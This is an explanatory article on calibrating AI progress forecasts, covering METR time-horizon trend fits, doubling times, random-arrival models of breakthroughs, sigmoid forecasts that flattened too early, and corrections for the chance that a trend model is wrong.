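# Calibrating confidence in AI progress forecasts that may omit unforeseen breakthroughs

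## Background on trend models, breakthroughs and calibration

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a trend model, which is a curve fitted to past measurements of what AI systems can do and extended into the future. The measured quantity, called the capability metric, may be a score on one benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), an index that combines many benchmarks, or a more familiar quantity, such as hours of human work. With added statistics, a trend model also gives probabilities, such as a 9% chance that AI systems will pass a certain threshold by a certain month. The curve has no explicit term for methods nobody has thought of yet, so forecasters have to decide how much this omission should change the number they state.

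### From test results to a doubling time

One of the most widely cited trend models comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit. METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. AI models usually work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

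The method goes back to Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. For about twenty tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve to the results of each AI model:

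probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fitted parameters are h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and a β of 0.86, an AI model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a twelve-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is close to the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues observed.

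Dates come in only after this. The researchers took the logarithm of each horizon, plotted it against the AI model's release date and fitted a straight line. With logarithms to base 2 the line is

log₂ h = a + b × date

and b is the number of doublings per year, so that 1/b is the doubling time in years. For 12 leading AI models the doubling time came out at 207 days. The endpoints give a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold rise, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, which makes one doubling every 190 days or so. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore a finding, and the method does not build it in.

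Forecasters extend the trend line until it reaches a chosen target. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Getting there from o3's 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, they take 3.7 years and end in late 2028. Extending the fitted line itself gives a later date because o3 was above it, and the paper's central estimate was mid-2029.

Current estimates show much faster growth. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public AI models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. METR warns that readings above 16 hours on the older tasks are unreliable. By the same arithmetic, going from 27 hours to 167 would take 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, which gives about September 2027.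 The two calculations use different sets of tasks, so their hours are not strictly interchangeable.

A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so a trend can continue after models have mastered any single test, but the scale's unit has no everyday meaning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

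### Doublings and the shape of the curve

On an ordinary axis, a series that runs from two seconds to 110 minutes looks like a flat line with a spike at the end, and the last one or two AI models almost entirely determine the fit. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling has the same height, so growth by a constant percentage becomes a straight line, and a single number, the doubling time, describes it. A doubling time of 207 days means 3.4-fold growth per year, and one of 3.6 months means tenfold.

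Equal multiples of the time horizon need not be equally hard to achieve, though, so a straight line on the chart does not guarantee a steady gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. By their estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

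An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, whereas the doubling time of a superexponential curve shrinks. Suppose that one doubling takes seven months and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months in total, so the curve would reach infinity after 70 months. An infinite value can be meaningful for time horizons. As Kwa and colleagues note, an AI system that could do every task human experts can do, however long, at the stated success rate would have an infinite horizon by definition.

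S-shaped curves, such as the logistic, begin like an exponential and later bend towards a ceiling. The bend is hard to detect early. A logistic curve lies 1% below its initial exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at half. A single time-horizon measurement is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, so one measurement could miss the bend even halfway to the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted their data very well (an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line and a hyperbola, a simple superexponential curve, fitted poorly. They declined to fit more flexible curves to 12 data points. These results are a sound reason to prefer the exponential as a description of past progress, but a weaker reason to trust it several doublings ahead.

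### Breakthroughs and trend breaks

Here, a breakthrough is a new method that raises the level or growth rate of a capability metric. It is unforeseen if the forecaster's model does not represent it. A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, upward or downward, whatever its cause. The usual example of a breakthrough that led to a trend break is reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* associates them with a fall in the doubling time from about 7 months to 3.5 and remarks that such advances are hard to anticipate.

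Trend breaks can have other causes. A limited supply of computing power could slow the trend even if methods got no worse. Changing the test tasks can also change the fitted slope, even when the AI models stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A long forecast depends heavily on whether a breakthrough changes the trend's level or its slope. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts month-long tasks about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The date would slip by 0.6 years if the true horizon were half as long, and by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. A method that immediately doubled every horizon would bring the date forward by 0.6 years, while one that halved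 the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Measurement noise comes from testing each AI model on a limited set of tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The noise grows as AI models approach the longest tasks available. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives the later Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Human task times are noisy too. When the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the intervals on single horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues explain that the trend's slope is more reliable than single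 horizons because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts the horizons of all AI models together.

Parameter uncertainty remains even if the curve has the right form, because a few data points cannot determine its height and slope exactly. Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled their tasks and runs 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and obtained a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. Over 6.5 doublings, that range puts the arrival date between 3.0 and 4.3 years ahead.

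Model error is the possibility that the curve has the wrong form, or that the trend breaks. A standard fitted interval leaves this out. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares to n points, the textbook variance of a forecast at date t is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where s² is the estimated variance of the points around the line, tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. The 1 accounts for the scatter of a new point, including measurement noise. The two fractions account for uncertainty in the height and slope of the line, and the last one grows as the forecast moves away from the data. Statisticians derive this formula by assuming that the straight line still holds at date t, so it contains no term for the chance that it does not.

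The uncertainty that an interval omits can be larger than the uncertainty it includes. Kwa and colleagues wrote beneath their forecast chart that it did not account for future changes in the trend or for doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, and that these made up most of their uncertainty. Later measurements support this. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The two shorter figures lie outside the earlier interval of 166 to 240 days. New tasks explain part of the gap, but the doubling time since 2024 was still only 109 days on the old tasks. The estimate therefore depends on which start date is chosen for the data, and an interval computed from one start date does not account for the other possible choices.

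### Probabilities, intervals and calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event defined clearly enough that someone can later decide whether it happened. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40, so the range from 15 to 40 hours was a 60% prediction interval. The range of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time is instead a confidence interval, which describes how precisely the data determine the slope of a past trend. Even if the estimated slope is right, the next AI model may fall far from the trend line.

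Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time, and about 60% of the forecaster's 60% intervals contain the outcome. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single result can show very little about it.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose 100 questions ask whether AI will reach certain scores by certain dates, and 50 turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling one question from another. A better-informed forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out yes, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 do. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they are far more informative. A proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by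 stating what they believe, can measure this difference. Moving every probability towards 50% as a precaution against unforeseen breakthroughs loses information, and moving them too far also makes the forecasts miscalibrated.

The 9% given at the start can be calculated from the November 2026 horizon of 27 hours and doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the trend reaches about 86 hours six months later, in late May 2027. The calculation assumes that noise and parameter uncertainty together give a normal distribution around that point, with a standard deviation of 0.72 doublings. A one-month horizon of 167 hours is 0.96 doublings higher, or 1.34 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching it is 9%.

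That is the model output. The forecaster knows that the model has no term for a new training method, a shortage of chips or a badly chosen curve. The adjusted forecast, which is the probability the forecaster states after allowing for such things, could reasonably be 5%, 9% or 15%, and the fitted line gives no basis for choosing among them. Waiting until May 2027 will not settle the question either, because the event is unlikely at any of these probabilities. A long record of earlier forecasts with known outcomes would help both in choosing a number and in judging whether it was a good one, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, lists the lack of such a record among the field's weaknesses.

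## What a fitted trend already assumes about breakthroughs

A trend line fitted to several years of data already includes part of the adjustment for unforeseen breakthroughs, because the breakthroughs in those years made the line steeper. For example, METR's time horizon data span the arrival of reasoning models, which raised the fitted slope even though the equation has no term for them. A forecaster who extends the line therefore assumes that new methods will keep coming at about the same rate, and with about the same effect, as before.

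New methods can contribute very unevenly to a trend that looks smooth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied training efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. They changed small language models one component at a time, measured how much computing power each component saved, and extrapolated to the scale of 2023. Their reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced. Two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352 (8.5 doublings of efficiency), and better balancing model size with the amount of training data cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.9 doublings). Most of the other changes they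 tested each saved less than a factor of two.

### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

A simple model makes the assumption exact. Let Y(t) be the base-2 logarithm of the capability metric after t years, so that one unit is one doubling. Ordinary improvement adds g doublings a year. Breakthroughs arrive independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year (a Poisson process), and each adds a jump J with mean μ and standard deviation s. If N breakthroughs have arrived by time t, then

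Y(t) = Y(0) + g × t + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

On average λt breakthroughs arrive in t years and each adds μ doublings, so the expected growth is (g + λμ) × t.

The variance over τ years has two parts. Jumps differ in size, which contributes s² for each arrival, or λτs² on average. The number of arrivals also varies. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, here λτ, and each additional arrival moves the total by μ, which contributes λτμ². Together they give

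extra variance = λτ × (μ² + s²)

Under the same formula, the slope from the first point to the last over a window of T years has an average of g + λμ and a variance of λ(μ² + s²)/T. The slope therefore tends to g + λμ as the window lengthens.

If g = 2, λ = 0.5, μ = 2 and s = 0, a breakthrough worth two doublings arrives every two years on average, and the long-run slope is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 doublings a year. Over the next two years, the expected growth is 6 doublings. The extra variance is 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2 doublings, or a factor of 4 in either direction.

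| Breakthroughs in two years | Probability | Total doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 4 | 16-fold |
| 1 | 37% | 6 | 64-fold |
| 2 | 18% | 8 | 256-fold |
| 3 or more | 8% | 10 or more | 1,024-fold or more |

In this example, the extended line is right on average but misses by a factor of four or more 63% of the time. Jumps of unequal size widen the range further. If the two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found were typical, μ would be 5.2 and s would be 3.3, making the variance 40% higher than with equal jumps. These figures only illustrate why s belongs in the formula, because two events are far too few to estimate μ or s, and training efficiency is a different quantity from the time horizon.

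Ordinary prediction intervals handle such jumps badly. Least squares treats the scatter around the line as independent from one AI model to the next, but the gain from a breakthrough carries over to every later AI model. Errors from jumps therefore accumulate, and their variance grows in proportion to the forecast horizon τ, while the scatter term in the textbook formula stays the same size at every horizon.

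### Counting breakthroughs twice

Suppose a forecaster in this example correctly measures the slope as 3 doublings a year. Because the trend model has no term for unforeseen breakthroughs, the forecaster adds λμ = 1 doubling a year to allow for them. The new slope is 4, or g + 2λμ, which counts every breakthrough twice. After two years, the forecast is 8 doublings instead of 6, a factor of four too high, and actual growth will reach 8 doublings by then only 26% of the time.

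The forecaster can avoid the error either by keeping the fitted slope and adding only the variance, or by estimating g from data with the breakthroughs removed and then adding λμ back. The second method requires deciding which past gains were breakthroughs, which the chart does not show.

AI assistance with AI research raises the same problem. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post critical of how people read METR's first results, asks whether the plot already factors in AI coding assistance from about 2023 to 2025. If such tools were already making researchers faster, the measured slope includes that benefit, and any adjustment should cover only help beyond it.

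### Short windows

The chance that a window of T years contains no breakthrough is e^(−λT). With λ = 0.5, it is 37% for two years, 14% for four and 5% for six. A forecaster whose two-year window contains no breakthroughs will measure a slope of 2 and will, on average, underestimate the following two years by 2 doublings. In that case, adding λμ to the slope would be correct, since the slope contains only g. There is also an 18% chance that a two-year window contains two breakthroughs, in which case the forecaster will measure a slope of 4 and, on average, overestimate the following two years by 2 doublings.

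METR's doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. All three windows include reasoning models, but these models affect the shortest window most. If reasoning gave a one-time lift, a forecaster who extends the slope since 2024 assumes a similar lift every couple of years.

Reasoning models seem to have brought faster progress as well as a one-time lift. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four capability metrics, judging each curve by how well it predicted data later than the points used to fit it. On three of the metrics (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models showed both an immediate jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth metric came from WeirdML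 V2, a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each answer in the same months, so "reasoning" covers several changes.

Part of the jump in time horizons may come from the measuring scale. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Most of the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found lies between those two horizons, and a modest improvement could move an AI model across it. The scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two metrics that accelerated do not use human task times.

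### When the expected growth should change

The random-arrival model treats each breakthrough as a jump in level. If each one instead permanently adds δ doublings a year to the slope, the expected slope after T years is g + λδT, but a line fitted to those T years has the average slope, g + λδT/2. With λ = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and six years of data, the line is too shallow by 0.75 doublings a year on the day of the forecast, and the gap keeps growing. A forecaster who believes that breakthroughs permanently raise the slope has good reason to raise the mean of the forecast as well as the variance.

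Breakthroughs may also start to arrive faster. If λ rose from 0.5 to 1 in the worked example, the expected slope would rise from 3 to 4. Some evidence of faster progress has begun to appear. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. These are rough judgments about a single company, and they overlap with the recent data. Someone who extrapolates from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months has already counted some of the speed-up, and should add only what is still to come.

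A possible breakthrough larger than any in the data is another reason to move the mean. If the worked example also includes a 5% chance each year of a breakthrough worth six doublings, a six-year record has a 74% chance of containing no such breakthrough, so the fitted slope will usually leave it out. Allowing for it raises expected growth by only 0.3 doublings a year but nearly doubles the yearly variance from breakthroughs, from 2 to 3.8. It therefore most affects forecasts of events well above the trend line. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* states that most scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development before 2028 involve a fairly large breakthrough that breaks the trend.

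All of these changes could happen in reverse, with breakthroughs becoming rarer or smaller. Growth that looks ordinary could also be the delayed benefit of earlier breakthroughs, in which case it will run out.

### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, build a forecast on this last possibility. They used METR's data on 15 AI models that had been the best available at release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid

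h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and the other letters are parameters, and they got an inflection point of June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper. A logistic curve has reached half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading AI models had horizons of somewhat over an hour and a half at that date, so the curve levels off at roughly three to four hours.

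Their preferred explanation divides capability into two technologies that multiply each other. The base model supplies one factor. Reasoning supplies another, which equals 1 for AI models without it:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

With sigmoids for both b and r, base capability passes its inflection point on November 21, 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model, and reasoning passes its own on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens. The slowdown was therefore still months away in this forecast, whereas it had already begun in the paper's other one.

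Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons. The last column gives the square root of that error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 |
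| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

These numbers do not show which curve would forecast best. Every error is in-sample, meaning each curve was judged on the same data it was fitted to, which favors curves with more parameters. The fitting procedures also differed. The single sigmoid was fitted by minimizing the same error the table reports, METR's line by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three two-part curves by maximizing the likelihood of the successes and failures on individual tasks. Squared errors in minutes also give almost no weight to the early AI models, whose horizons were seconds or a few minutes long. The single sigmoid therefore depends mainly on AI models from late 2024 onwards, so it has the weakness of a short window.

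The paper's theorem concerns a simplified product of k sigmoids,

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

in which x is time and the inflection points lie α apart, with α at least 2. Long before its inflection point each factor grows like eˣ, and long after it the factor is nearly constant. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of factors that have not yet levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove that f grows in proportion to e^(kx), within a factor of five, up to time zero. Between the inflection points it behaves approximately like exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²), so its growth rate falls steadily towards zero. After the last inflection point it stays between ¼ and 1. With four technologies, the growth rate would step down from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

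This proves that a fixed set of technologies, each with a ceiling, ends in a plateau, but not when the plateau comes or that the set is fixed. On a logarithmic chart, the theorem's curve also bends downward throughout, while METR's measurements bend upward after 2024. The simplified product in the theorem cannot reproduce that upward bend. The two-part regression can, because its reasoning factor stays close to 1 until reasoning models appear.

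Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the in-sample errors, the extra parameters and the unequal fitting methods. They also say that the multiplicative assumption still needs validation and that two components are a coarse division. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their work as evidence that existing forecasts are fragile. Their central claim is that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely that is.

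In the notation of the random-arrival model, they set g to zero and let each breakthrough add its doublings gradually. A slope of 3 doublings a year could come from g = 2 plus a two-doubling breakthrough every two years, or from g = 0 plus a six-doubling breakthrough every two years. The fitted line would be the same in both cases, so it can't resolve the disagreement about g. If breakthroughs stopped, growth would eventually slow to 2 doublings a year in the first case and stop in the second.

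Experiments on individual methods provide some evidence. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power than LSTMs to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimated a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and extrapolated to 352 for 2023. The gains from this one invention kept increasing with computing budgets, which grew about fourfold a year for notable AI models. Such growth can continue for many years after the invention without any new idea, but it supports a positive g only while budgets keep rising.

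### Forecasts that flattened too early

Sigmoid forecasts had a poor record before anyone applied them to time horizons. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that this is because early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but almost none about the force that will later slow it. They constructed a family of curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited and perfectly accurate data from below that level could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point kept moving later with the forecast date until the real one arrived.

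They see the same bias in real forecasts, which tend to place the inflection point close to the present and leave the ceiling very uncertain. Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed repeatedly since the 1950s. A July 2020 paper forecast a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections, but the count was at least ten times higher by September 2021. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. That sensitivity helps explain how one team could place the inflection point far in the future and another in the past.

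Scott Alexander responded to the paper in May 2026 in an Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but objects to the habit of expecting it to happen at the moment of the analysis. He points to United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which kept predicting that the decline would slow, though it continued at the same pace. Successive World Energy Outlook forecasts likewise predicted that solar power's growth would level off, but each year it grew as before. He ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues above both as an example of the mistake, because the next AI model after their analysis landed far above their curve. He suggests replacing the fitted ceiling, for trends that nobody understands, with a rule of thumb based on how long the trend has already lasted.

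Alexander chose his cases because they failed in one direction, so they cannot show how often trends continue. Another of his examples, the airspeed record, points the opposite way. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, with a better one replacing each that reached its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to build the next. Progress looked steady as long as new generations came, much as Ge and colleagues describe, but anyone who extended the curve past the last one would have been badly wrong.

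Later measurements count heavily against the single sigmoid. On December 19, 2025, before the paper's date of February 9, 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, already above the implied ceiling. That estimate was too imprecise to settle the question, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) notes that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and its whole 95% interval was above the ceiling. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. By November, public AI models had reached 27 hours, about seven to nine times the ceiling. METR's change of tasks explains little of this gap, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

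The two-part forecast failed in a different way. It stayed close to METR's older exponential until July 2026, and both were too low. The exponential, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at the old seven-month doubling time, gives a horizon of a little under four hours for February 2026, a third of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The plateau that the two-part forecast predicted for the second half of the year has not appeared either. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons still doubling every 3.6 months in November.

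None of this refutes the conditional claim that growth would end without new breakthroughs. Developers may have found some in 2026, or reasoning may have had more room to improve than the fitted sigmoid allowed, and the time horizons look the same in both cases. A fair test would need a period without a new breakthrough, identified by some means other than the capability metric, because if people infer a breakthrough whenever growth continues, no measurement could count against the claim.

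## Allowing for the chance that the trend model is wrong

A trend model's output is a conditional probability. If a model gives a 5% chance that AI will pass some threshold within a year, that number holds only if the curve, the data and the calculations are good enough for the question. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, and they correct for it with a basic rule of probability. For an event X,

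P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(sound) + P(X | model unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the trend model gives an event a 5% chance. The forecaster thinks the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the event would have a 30% chance if it were not. The adjusted forecast is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, or 10%, twice the model's output. The case where the model is unsound contributes 60% of that total, so if the event happens, the forecaster should think the model was probably unsound.

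The formula can also take the form

P(X) = m + q × (u − m)

where m is the model output, q is the chance that the model is unsound, and u is the probability of the event in that case. Ord and colleagues expected the correction to matter mainly when m is very low, and suggest that it might change 10% only to 10.001%. They had in mind arguments with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Few people would trust a trend in AI capability that much, and with q at 20% the correction matters for ordinary forecasts too.

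The value of q limits how far the forecast can move. The earlier example gave a 9% chance of a one-month time horizon by late May 2027. With q at 20%, the adjusted forecast can only lie between 7.2% (if u is zero) and 27.2% (if u is one). Raising the forecast to 15% requires a u of 39%. Lowering it to 5% requires a q of at least 44%, which means thinking the model is nearly as likely to be unsound as sound.

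### Limits on extreme probabilities

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over one in a million. The report's estimate hardly matters, since one in a trillion would give almost the same result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the argument behind that figure is far larger.

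If q is 20% and u is 30%, the adjusted forecast stays between 6% and 86%, whatever the model's output. The limits vary by event because u does. For an event the forecaster would expect even without the model, u might be 90%, which would raise the upper limit to 98%.

Doubt about a trend model should move the forecast part of the way back toward what the forecaster would have believed without it. Similarly, an election model that gives a candidate a 99.9999999% chance has moved the forecaster a long way from even odds, and doubts about its code or its polls should undo part of that move. Doubts about a lottery draw should not change a ticket's one-in-a-billion chance, because that number already reflects having no reason to favor any ticket, and a rigged draw would be no more likely to help this ticket than another. Ord and colleagues make a less general argument, which applies to extreme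 probabilities. If a model gives one in a billion and is wrong, the true value is probably higher, because practically any other value is, and the reverse holds near certainty.

Real election models have often been too confident. Political scientists quoted on Election Law Blog found that, in US congressional elections, outcomes that should occur once in 10,000 elections according to existing models occur nearly every year. Just before the 2016 presidential election, which Hillary Clinton lost, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* put her chance of winning at 98% to 99%. Its author noted that a more conservative assumption would give about 95%, and that probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. Allowing a 10% chance that the model was unsound, and giving Clinton even odds in that case, would have capped the forecast at 95%. One election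 can't show which number was right, but the frequency of supposedly one-in-10,000 outcomes does show that the congressional models were overconfident.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(sound), Ord and colleagues split it into three parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question, even if not strictly true. For a time-horizon forecast, the theory might be that steady growth in computing power and research produces steady gains in capability. The model is the straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the calculations include the code that fits it. Chances of 95% for the theory, 86% for the model and 98% for the calculations would multiply to the 80% in the worked example.

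Calculation errors are common enough to deserve a separate term. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription. Many of these errors are harmless. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress at the current pace.

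Other errors change a forecast substantially. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, found a bug in the model. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the project reports that fixing the bug pushed the median date back by nine months. Together, the corrections and improvements moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

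The same trend curve can be adequate for a forecast six months ahead but not for one five years ahead. If a trend had a constant 20% chance of breaking each year, it would have an 80% chance of lasting one year, 51% of lasting three and 33% of lasting five. A forecaster should therefore not use the same value of q for every date.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce q. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. Forecasts of AI progress rarely get a reduction this large, because many curves rely on the same METR measurements and would all fail if METR's tasks represented real work poorly.

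### Averaging over rival curves

The formula has only two branches, but a forecaster can often name several ways in which the preferred curve might be wrong. Averaging gives each named model its own branch:

P(X) = w₁ × P(X | M₁) + w₂ × P(X | M₂) + … + wₙ × P(X | Mₙ)

Each model's weight starts at the forecaster's prior probability for that model. The forecaster then multiplies each weight by the probability of new data under that model and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two curves start with equal weights and the next measurement is three times as probable under one as under the other, the weights become 75% and 25%. The data should be new or held back from the fit, since in-sample errors favor flexible curves.

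Current data on time horizons give little reason to change the weights on competing models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves for ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two curves that allow faster growth, and one with a ceiling. It scored each curve on how well it predicted observations left out of the fit. The scores were too close to separate the curves, yet the forecasts differed by years. The average date for a 125-year horizon was July 2032 for the straight line and December 2029 for a quadratic curve, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached that horizon. The paper also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the estimate of that date stayed close to the prior after fitting the data.

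Leaving out one observation at a time is an easy test for a curve, because the remaining data usually include AI models from before and after the omitted one. A forecasting curve has to predict results for AI models that come after the last one in the data. Epoch AI's comparison comes closer to testing that, because it used later data to evaluate the curves.

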